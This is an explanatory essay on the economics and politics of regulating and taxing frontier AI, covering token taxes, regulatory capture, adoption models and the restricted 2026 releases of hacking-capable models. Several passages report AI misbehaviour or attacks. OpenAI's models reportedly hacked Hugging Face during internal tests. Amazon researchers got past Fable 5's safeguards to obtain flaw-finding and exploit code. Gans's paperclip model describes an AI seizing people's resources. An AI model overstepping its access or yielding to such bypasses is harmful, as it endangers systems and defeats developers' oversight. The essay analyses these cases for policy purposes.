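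The plan leaves the host government free to impose safety rules, and even to halt development until a company meets them. That exception is necessary, but it weakens the pledge, because a government could use a safety rule to force a company to sell cheaply. It also lets companies describe any expensive safety rule as expropriation. Shareholders with enough influence to defeat a confiscatory tax may also use that influence against rules that would protect the public.

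### Contracts and formulas

A government can make a more specific promise by agreeing to buy a product before anyone has developed it. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. For the safety tool, a government could sign a contract to pay 128 on delivery, which would give the investor the same profit as under the promised 20% tax. If the government refused to pay, the investor could sue.

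The contract has to define a working tool. If the test is too easy, a lab can pass it with something useless, and if officials can change the test later, the hold-up problem returns. US federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience and pay the supplier's costs but not its expected profit. Putting the money in an independent trust would strengthen the commitment. But purchase commitments suit products that officials can describe in advance, and much alignment research aims at solutions nobody can yet describe.

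In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House, where it went to two committees. The bill would set a tax formula for large AI companies across the industry, based on either the value of the tokens their models process or their AI revenue, whichever raises more. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise automatically with unemployment.

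Under such a formula, investors know in advance how the tax will respond to events, and officials don't have to choose a rate when a company's profits are most tempting to tax. At 3%, the investor in the safety tool would keep 155.2 of the 160. But unemployment is an imperfect trigger, because an ordinary recession would raise the tax even if AI hadn't caused the job losses.

Congress can also rewrite the formula. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, see an advantage in taxes because the Senate can pass them through a special budget procedure with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But this also makes it harder for a company to trust that a low rate will last, since a later simple majority could raise it.

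### The case for and against taxing AI

Politicians in both parties are interested in taxing AI. Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, opposes such taxes but notes that President Trump wants AI companies to give something back to the public and that the Republican senator Josh Hawley is open to a tax. Among Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden would tax data centres and reduce their tax benefits, and Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on the centres' energy use. Some executives also support AI taxes, according to Osmonbekov. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from using models, and the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said it would be willing to pay 10% on tokens.

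These proposals have different purposes. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, says the House bill would pay for new jobs and help offset the tax break companies get when they automate work. Other proposals aim to pay for power lines or share the profits of AI. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are arguing about which tax to use before deciding what it should achieve.

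A company that dislikes a tax on data centres can build its next centre elsewhere. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. Companies will find it hard to avoid the tax at their existing Virginia centres, but other states can compete for new ones. The tax could therefore look successful for several years before the lost investment became obvious.

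*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing tokens where customers use them, so that companies can't reduce the tax by moving their data centres. If a customer in Greece pays $1 for tokens and the rate is 10%, Greece receives 10 cents wherever the data centre is. Countries without AI companies of their own could also raise money this way.

A tax on tokens would mainly miss businesses that run freely available models on their own machines, because they never buy tokens. Tax officials would also have to trust the seller's count, which can include reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the count, but they concede that auditors would currently need access to the models' inner workings. Governments could also face foreign pressure. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed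 its digital companies, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together.

Critics argue that AI taxes would make the whole economy less productive. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) expects a tax on computing power to slow productivity growth, push investment abroad and do little for workers. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings Institution study that compares such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

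Korinek (2026), the economist who made that comparison and who has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, does not oppose all AI taxes. He distinguishes between AI services that consumers buy for themselves and AI that businesses use to produce other things. Taxing only the consumer services would leave the incentive to invest largely intact. Irwin and colleagues adopt this rule, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would not be taxed. But a company that replaces its accountants with AI is also using AI to produce something else, so the rule would exempt the automation that the House bill is meant to discourage.

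A low rate would do less damage than the critics suggest, but more than it first appears. A 3% tax on revenue takes 30% of the profit of a company with a 10% profit margin, and companies that are losing money still have to pay it. Irwin and colleagues would exempt small firms and might delay the tax until AI profits become transformative. A delay protects young companies, but if lawmakers also wait to set the rate, they will choose it when they are most tempted to break earlier promises.

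Very high tax rates may also raise less than governments expect. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how productive AI must become to fund a public transfer worth 11% of US GDP. If the government captures about 15% of the income from AI, AI must be roughly 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. Capturing 33% lowers that threshold to 3.2 times. Under the same formula, capturing all of the income would lower it only to about 1.5 times. The model assumes that people invest the same share of output however much the government takes, so it probably overstates the gain from nationalisation. A government could therefore rule out confiscation in advance without giving up most of what it hopes to collect.

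These taxes reward a lab for being careful only if lawmakers design them to. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that score well on safety tests, which would give labs a financial return on safety work that customers won't pay for. They warn that labs could learn to pass the tests without reducing the danger. Regulators would have to keep changing the tests to prevent this, and each change could take away a tax cut that a lab had already spent money to earn. Announcing in advance when and how the tests will change would limit that risk, but it would also give labs more time to work on passing the tests instead of reducing the danger.

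## Why "regulate or tax it later" may fail

Labs worry that a government will take too much from them once they have invested, but a government may also do too little. It may allow a capability now, intending to regulate or tax it once the effects are clear, and then fail to do so. It may be unwilling because a strict rule would by then hurt voters who work for AI companies or own their shares, or unable because the companies have become too strong to overrule. Both problems can occur at once, since a government might be too weak to tax the largest labs and still overtax the smaller ones.

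### How an industry can outgrow its regulator

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the regulation of a new industry as a race. Policymakers need time to learn what to regulate, and companies use the same time to gain political influence. The argument has four steps:

1. People learn what harm a technology does mostly by using it, so a government can't write good rules before companies start selling it.
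2. Wider use teaches the government more, but it also makes the industry larger.
3. As the industry grows, it gains political power.
4. The industry uses that power to block or reshape the rules, so by the time the government knows what to do, it may no longer be able to do it.

Nobody yet knows what the right rules for AI are, so a government cannot set them before the industry grows, the way it could with a familiar technology.

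The third step needs the most support, because rich industries do not always get their way. Callander relies on Mancur Olson's theory of interest groups, which holds that politicians respond to people who care enough about an issue to change their vote or give money, and can ignore everyone else. Callander lists four sources of influence: the number of voters who work in the industry or supply it, public sympathy, money, and whether those voters live in places that decide elections. A lab with 5,000 employees in San Francisco has plenty of money but few votes in any closely fought district. Money alone can still bring a lot of influence, however. According to Callander, the cryptocurrency industry used its largest firms' market value to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

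Companies that entered the market first can also lobby for standards that suit their own technology and put later rivals at a disadvantage. Newcomers then have reason to copy the leaders' approach. For example, a small lab might develop a kind of model whose reasoning is easier for people to inspect. If the official safety tests are designed for the leading labs' models, the small lab has to pay for tests that don't fit its own, and the safer design may never reach customers.

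### When waiting is worth the risk

Suppose a government can restrict a capability today at a loss of 20, mostly in forgone benefits. If it waits, there is a 30% chance that the capability turns out to cause harm of 100. The government can then prevent that harm at a loss of 20 if it still has the power to act, but otherwise it suffers the full 100.

A government certain to keep its power should wait, because waiting costs it only 30% of 20, or 6, on average. A government certain to lose its power should act now, because waiting would cost it 30. If p is the chance of remaining able to act, the expected cost of waiting is

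0.3 × (20p + 100(1 − p)) = 30 − 24p

This is less than 20 only if p is above about 42%.

The threshold rises with the size of the possible harm. If the harm were 200, the government would need a 74% chance of remaining able to act. If the harm were still 100 but its probability were only 15%, waiting would be better even for a government certain to lose that ability, because the expected harm would be 15.

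Similarly, a government that gives up 10 units of tax revenue today to collect 30 from a larger industry later comes out ahead on average only if its chance of collecting the 30 is above one in three.

On Callander's account, p falls while the government waits. If p starts at 90% and drops by ten percentage points a year, the government has a little under five years to learn what it needs to know. It would also have to notice that it was losing power, which is hard when nobody has yet tried to pass a strict rule.

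### Does society learn about harm from time or from use?

Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI while it is still learning about the dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption. In their model, each industry uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not have a disaster in store, and if one happens, some industries can't switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology when

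extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being unable to switch back

Every year without a disaster makes a future one look less likely. In the paper's example, the chance that AI will ever cause a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%. Industries should therefore adopt AI in order of danger, starting with the least dangerous.

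The example also assumes that half the industries using AI could not switch back, and that a disaster would cost each of them one to five times its output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. But if the damage is smaller than the output AI produces, faster progress is a reason to adopt AI sooner.

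In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. The economists suggest taxing its use before any disaster, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low. They set aside taxes imposed after a disaster, partly because a threat to impose them may not be credible. After a disaster, companies would already have stopped using AI wherever they could, so the tax would no longer change their behavior.

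Their model assumes that society learns at the same speed however many industries use AI. The economist Joshua Gans changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), which considers a government that can discover harm only by letting people use the technology.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 40 in each. The average result is a loss of 2 per period, so a government that could learn nothing from using AI would refuse it. If full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, the government can withdraw a harmful AI before the second. It then gains 20 if AI is safe and loses 30 if it is not, for an average gain of 5. This makes it worthwhile to adopt AI immediately, even though the government expects a loss in the first period.

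If laboratory tests could show for certain whether AI was safe, the government would do better to skip the first period and adopt AI in the second only if it was safe. Its average gain would be 7, compared with 5 from immediate use. Less reliable tests would have to detect a harmful AI about 78% of the time for waiting to do as well as immediate use.

The two papers therefore differ mainly in whether they assume that people learn about harm over time or through use. Neither assumption suits every capability. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, so a government gains little by waiting for public use to reveal this. Laboratory tests reveal less when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI might discourage pupils at first but also offer them new ways to learn.

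Gans's case for early use also depends on the government being able to withdraw a harmful AI. If it could not, the government in the example would lose 60 instead of 30, and full adoption would lose 4 on average. Adoption breaks even at a 44% chance of being able to withdraw, which is close to the earlier 42% only by coincidence. Gans analyses reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases and leaves out the concentration of political and market power. Callander connects the two cases, because adoption is harder to reverse once everyone uses the technology. Wide early use therefore makes it harder for the government to act on what it learns from that use.

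Small trials are a way to learn without giving up as much control. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans prefers them to a pause in development because they can reveal harm while it is still possible to limit the damage. A trial in a few hospitals can show whether a new system misleads doctors without making its supplier powerful. Small trials reveal less about dangers that appear only at scale, such as many AI agents attacking the same bank.

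### Power as protection from taxes

A funder might hesitate to build something powerful enough to escape its control. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) applies this idea to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, an example philosophers use to show how a harmless goal could lead an AI to seize everything people own.

A paperclip-making AI could make more paperclips if it had the power to take people's resources. Gans assumes that it can gain this power only by creating a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. The second AI would be stronger and have a different goal, so it would take the first AI's resources too. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the second AI on. It would still create AIs that do research, because they could not take anything from it. Without the power to take resources, it would have to trade for them, which leaves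 people no worse off.

The result depends on the AI having to create a separate agent. If it can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goal, it has no reason not to do so. Gans says the paper cannot settle whether such self-improvement is possible. The result also fails if AIs are better than people at controlling other AIs.

In the model, the reason for human funders to hold back applies only to a company that expects to lose control of what it builds. A company that expects to stay in control has the opposite incentive, because a capability that gives it power may also protect it from taxation.

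Suppose a company can build one of two systems. The first does medical research and earns 100, which the government will tax at 40%, so the company keeps 60. The second runs the government's own payments and military networks. It earns only 80, but the government depends on it so heavily that it never dares to tax the company more than 10%, so the company keeps 72. The company chooses the second system, although it earns less before tax. If the company would lose all 72 by losing control of the second system, it would switch to the first only if the risk of losing control exceeded about 17%.

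A higher future tax makes protection from it more valuable. If the government announced a 60% rate, the company would keep 40 from medical research but still keep 72 from the system the government can't do without. A threat to tax AI heavily later could therefore lead companies to build capabilities that would defeat the tax. The government could weaken this incentive by keeping a second supplier for every essential system. There is no good evidence that labs choose projects to avoid future taxes, but Fox describes the same strategy when warning that companies can prepare for a backlash by making themselves indispensable.

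### What happened in the United States in 2026

The midterm elections in November 2026 tested whether the AI industry could use its money to gain political power. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis published that month by the news site Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour safety rules did well. It also considered strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

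This result counts against the simple theory that the richest side wins. It fits Callander's longer list better, because the industry had money but lacked public sympathy. AP reported before the election that many voters opposed data centres. But the test was limited, because Transformer found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Olson's theory suggests that an industry will have more success influencing rules where few voters are watching. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish its framework for the most powerful models. The framework determines which models it covers and which "trusted partners" get early access to them. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it.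 There may be good security reasons for the secrecy, but it also gives large labs a chance to shape the rules in their favour, as Callander's account of early entrants predicts.

The dispute over state AI laws also shows the contrast between open votes and decisions made elsewhere. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order intended to block such regulation.

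The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September put off binding rules. Its text, much of which appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, acknowledges that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time". Until then, each company promises four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
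- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The government has asked less of AI companies as their models have become more powerful. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord does not say what auditors must test, and no federal agency supervises the companies. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told AP that the companies' voluntary commitments under President Biden had included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the new accord lacks. The Trump administration had also cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government.

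The best defence of the accord is that it can change as quickly as the technology. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for a government licence, and that the FTC could punish companies that break a public promise. The FTC has since begun investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. But the vaguer a promise is, the harder it is to prove that a company broke it. A broken promise to test every model for hacking ability before release would be easier to prove than a broken promise of "robust" controls.

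The accord is better evidence that the government lacked the will to regulate than that it lacked the power. Trump has called AI a "Golden Goose" and told reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing". Officials were able to act when they wanted to. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In June, the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, then lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Callander's theory is therefore still a warning about the future, at least where national security is at stake. This matters because an election can restore a government's will more easily than its power.

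### Company promises to halt

Companies may not stop by themselves if a model becomes too dangerous, even if a government that postpones regulation hopes they will. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named the same four when it found that even the companies leading on safety were retreating from earlier commitments. It gave its best overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

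Seven experts gave the grades based on their judgement of public information and answers from the companies that chose to respond. The institute also has its own position, and in 2023 it published the open letter that called for a six-month pause. The finding about weaker promises is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check whether a company has changed its published policy.

These company promises suffer from the same time inconsistency as government promises. A promise to halt at a dangerous level of capability attracts staff and customers while that level is years away, but the lab could lose its lead by keeping the promise later. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run shows that a lab can still choose to stop, but a regulator could not have counted on that choice in advance.

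In a November declaration with six governments, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made a new promise to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce it. The declaration could still be useful if it leads governments to write the same duty into law while the companies publicly support it.

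### The case for waiting

In finance, an option is the right, but not the duty, to do something later. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies this idea to regulation. A government that waits can still act when it knows more, so losing that flexibility counts against an early rule. In the earlier example, a government certain to keep its power to act faces a cost of 20 if it acts now and 6 if it waits, so the flexibility is worth 14.

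Rinehart adds that existing law still applies to AI while governments wait. The US federal government has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and its agencies can order product recalls and protect consumers. These powers help most after a product has injured identifiable people and are less useful against a single catastrophe. Rinehart considers detection more important than prevention for such a catastrophe, but detection helps only if somebody can still respond in time.

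The comparison with finance leaves out the danger that Callander describes. The owner of a share option can normally count on the seller to honour it, but while a government waits, the companies it might regulate can lobby to take away its option to act.

A stronger argument for waiting is that governments often write bad early rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made almost irrelevant, and SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. That figure excludes earlier research, so it understates the model's cost, but the bill's cutoff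 would still have become outdated quickly.

Suppose the early rule in the example has a one-in-five chance of missing the harm completely. If it does, the government is where it would have been had it waited, except that it has already spent 20. Waiting is then better if the chance of remaining able to act exceeds about 21%, half the earlier threshold. A government that doubts its own rules should therefore be more willing to wait, even if it may lose the ability to act later.

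Uncertainty about rules can also discourage useful inventions. Gans cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Some of the lost inventions might have protected patients.

Congress rarely passes laws, a fact that both supporters and opponents of early rules can cite. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock. A bad early rule could therefore last for years, but a government that waits may be unable to pass a good one later.

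### Building the state's capacity first

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate well later. They would protect employees who warn officials about danger, pay for government testing, hire more technical experts, help labs guard against theft, and require companies to report on their most powerful models. They argue that governments should accept almost any financial cost, because even a small improvement in how society handles a change as large as the industrial revolution would be worth it.

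In the example, a government with a 30% chance of remaining able to act should restrict the capability now, because that would cost 20, while waiting would cost 22.8. Suppose spending 3 on staff, testing and information would raise that chance to 80%. Waiting would then cost 10.8, or 13.8 including the 3, so the government would do better to wait. Each additional ten percentage points lowers the cost of waiting by 2.4.

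The proposed measures would cost companies little. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule drafted under Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Waiting is riskier, because an agency needs years to hire experts and learn how to test models. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it may not be ready in time.

An agency with better information and more staff can still lose to a powerful industry. It might show that a model is dangerous and fail to persuade Congress to restrict it. Better information and more staff help with the politics only indirectly, for example when the agency publishes test results and voters start to care about a danger they had ignored.

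Conditional rules deal with this problem more directly, and Winter and Bullock include them among the flexible rules they recommend. Congress could pass a law now that requires outside approval for any model able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The law would cost companies little until a model reached that level. To escape it then, the industry would have to persuade Congress to repeal it, which is usually harder than stopping a new law. The weakness of this approach is that companies would have reason to dispute whether a model had reached that level.

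Callander's first remedy is to give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes too strong. US legislators usually need a large majority to change an agency's powers, which partly protects the agency from lobbying. Callander suggests that finance might look very different if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after them. The industry could still capture the agency by influencing its staff, so Congress would need to choose carefully who runs it.

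Callander's second remedy is to keep the sources of political influence in separate companies. A government might block mergers between the richest labs and businesses that employ many voters. The companies would then be more likely to lobby against one another and reveal what they know about each other's products. They might still unite against a rule that threatened them all.

Giving a government new powers is also risky, because it could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, and cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of the problem. Testing and reporting are safer to expand, because officials learn what a model can do without gaining control of it.

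A tax formula set in advance, like the one in the House bill on AI taxes, would also avoid a new vote once companies had become powerful. But the Senate can change a tax by a simple majority, so the industry could undo the formula more easily than it could abolish an agency or repeal a conditional safety rule.

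## When companies and governments withhold a capability

US law does not require a company to get approval before releasing a powerful AI model. In 2026, when models became good enough at hacking to alarm officials, companies and the government decided case by case who could use each one.

### Is it better to release or withhold?

A developer might have a model that is very good at finding software flaws. If it sold the model to everyone, it might earn 20 a month, while customers who used the model to repair their own systems gained 30 and criminals did 90 in damage. Society as a whole would lose 40 a month, so it would be better off if nobody outside the company had the model. But if the developer had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it would gain 11 a month by releasing the model.

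Offering the model only to vetted security teams may be better than either choice. The developer might then earn 5 a month, the teams might gain 25, and leaks might cause damage of 10, for a net gain of 20.

The developer also has to consider how soon a rival will release a similar model. If a rival will sell an equally good model to everyone in three months, withholding prevents only three months of damage, unless defenders use that time to reduce later damage too. If the vetted teams repair enough flaws to halve the damage criminals can do later, they save 45 a month even after the rival's release. If the rival's model is already on sale, withholding sacrifices revenue and useful work without stopping many criminals. However, two labs can each use this argument to excuse a release by citing the other's model.

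A rival can come close to matching a withheld capability within weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a little over two weeks later. Tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). But OpenAI reserved a version with fewer safeguards for vetted defenders, so Anthropic's restraint still had some effect.

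A developer can withhold a capability by not building it, by keeping it inside the company, or by releasing it only to selected users. Not building it gives the most protection, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist. But it is hard to leave out a single skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which customers want. A lab can also delay building a stronger model, as Anthropic did when it put off a training run in November.

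Keeping a finished model inside the company stops outsiders from using it, but a thief could still copy it and the model could still cause harm. Transformer reported in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during internal tests, before any customer had used them.

### Why a tax may not stop a harmful release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows why a tax equal to the harm can fail to give a developer the right incentive when the developer and the rest of society disagree about the risk.

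Their model has one developer, N households and two periods. Each sale of the AI product harms everyone a little, including the developer. In the first period, the developer can sell to a limited number of users to learn how harmful the product is. The economists call this beta testing. In the second period, the developer releases the product to everyone or withdraws it.

Without regulation, the developer considers only the harm to itself. If there are 99 households and each sale earns 50, the developer keeps selling until a sale harms it by more than 50. Society would want it to stop when a sale harms each person by more than 0.5, because the total harm to the 99 households and the developer is then more than 50.

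The government could charge the developer for damage after it happens, which works if everyone agrees about the odds. Suppose a release would earn 60 and a failure would cause damage of 1,000. The regulator thinks a failure has a 10% chance, but the developer believes the chance is 2%. The developer expects to pay 20 and releases the product, although the regulator expects damage of 100 and therefore a net loss of 40. As with liability in general, the charge deters less if the developer could not afford to pay for all the damage.

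Charging the regulator's own estimate of 100 in advance would prevent this release. It would not fix the testing stage, because an optimistic developer expects good results and so places a higher value on a test. In the model, the chance that a test reveals the harm is

(number of test users ÷ number that guarantees an answer)^α

If a test on 10,000 users is certain to give an answer and α is 0.5, a test on 1,600 users has a 40% chance of giving one, and a test on 6,400 has an 80% chance. The best test size then rises with the square of the ratio of the information's value to the cost of testing. If a regulator prefers 1,600 users, a developer that thinks this ratio is twice as high would therefore prefer 6,400.

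The regulator could correct the difference with a tax only if it knew what each developer believed. If optimists had to pay more, every developer would claim to be a pessimist. A single rate for all developers would leave some tests too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

1. If the expected harm to everyone is smaller than the benefit, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it limits the number of test users, to 1,600 in this example.
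2. After the test, the regulator revises its estimate of the harm and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. If the test reveals nothing, the original estimate stands and the developer must withdraw.

The limit works whatever the developer believes, so the regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk. The limit also works when the developer could not pay for the damage. The regulator chooses between approval and withdrawal after seeing the results, so it does not have to make a promise that it would later want to break.

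The rule relies on developers being at least as optimistic as society, since a limit cannot make a pessimistic developer test on more people. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let the developer choose how novel its product is. The rule does not guarantee the best outcome in that version, because the developer may choose the wrong degree of novelty before testing begins.

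Two of the model's other assumptions matter more for AI. The first is that there are no rivals, so nobody else releases the product during the test. The second is that withdrawing the product ends the harm. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose parameters people have already downloaded.

### The limited releases of 2026

| Model | Limit began | Who decided | First users under the limit | Wider access |
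|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Anthropic | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations | About 150 more organisations from June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | US government | Nobody | Everyone from 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June | US government | Nobody | Some US organisations after approval on 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 companies | Everyone from 9 July |
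| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | Google | Governments and trusted partners | No date given at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | OpenAI | Businesses | In phases |

Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview while it was discussing the model with US officials. As evidence, it cited flaws the model had found in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The software's maintainers repaired these flaws, which shows that the discoveries were real even though Anthropic had an interest in making its model look impressive.

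Anthropic gave partners access to the model through Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and some had used it for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, though maintainers have repaired flaws much more slowly than AI has found them.

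The programme cost Anthropic up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain free software. Anthropic also gave up the revenue from a general release, an amount it has not published. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. OpenAI later priced the strongest version of GPT-5.6 at $5 and $30 for the same amounts. A company can therefore profit from offering a model only to selected customers, even though it gives up other revenue.

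### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both versions for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

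The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

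If those results are right, the order prevented almost no harm, because attackers could get the same help from models already on sale. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models also posed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

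A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's response to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials may also have had classified evidence. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the officials' letter gave no specific details of the concern. On the public evidence, the order looks hard to justify.

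The restriction also cut customers off from Fable 5 for 18 days. Legion, a legal technology startup, sued the government, saying the resulting harm threatened its existence. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose analysts had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access during the dispute, according to Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. To regain permission, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

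Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating such bypasses. It would measure how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. A government that used the scale would have to compare a new model with the models criminals already have before restricting it.

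### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

President Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful models ten days before the action against Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", so officials could study it before even the selected defenders received it. Press reports often say incorrectly that the 30 days come before public release.

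Officials had until 1 August to design this framework, but in June they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

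OpenAI's evidence did not show an extreme danger. In tests on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the strongest version found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not produce a working attack on its own. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* therefore placed it below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI acknowledged that tests cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools, which is a reasonable argument for a phased release.

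The limit delayed the public launch by 13 days. OpenAI complained that the limit kept the best tools from defenders as well as ordinary customers. Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received government permission after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", and the executive order rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence. But the government had just forced a competitor's model off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order. Hashim calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

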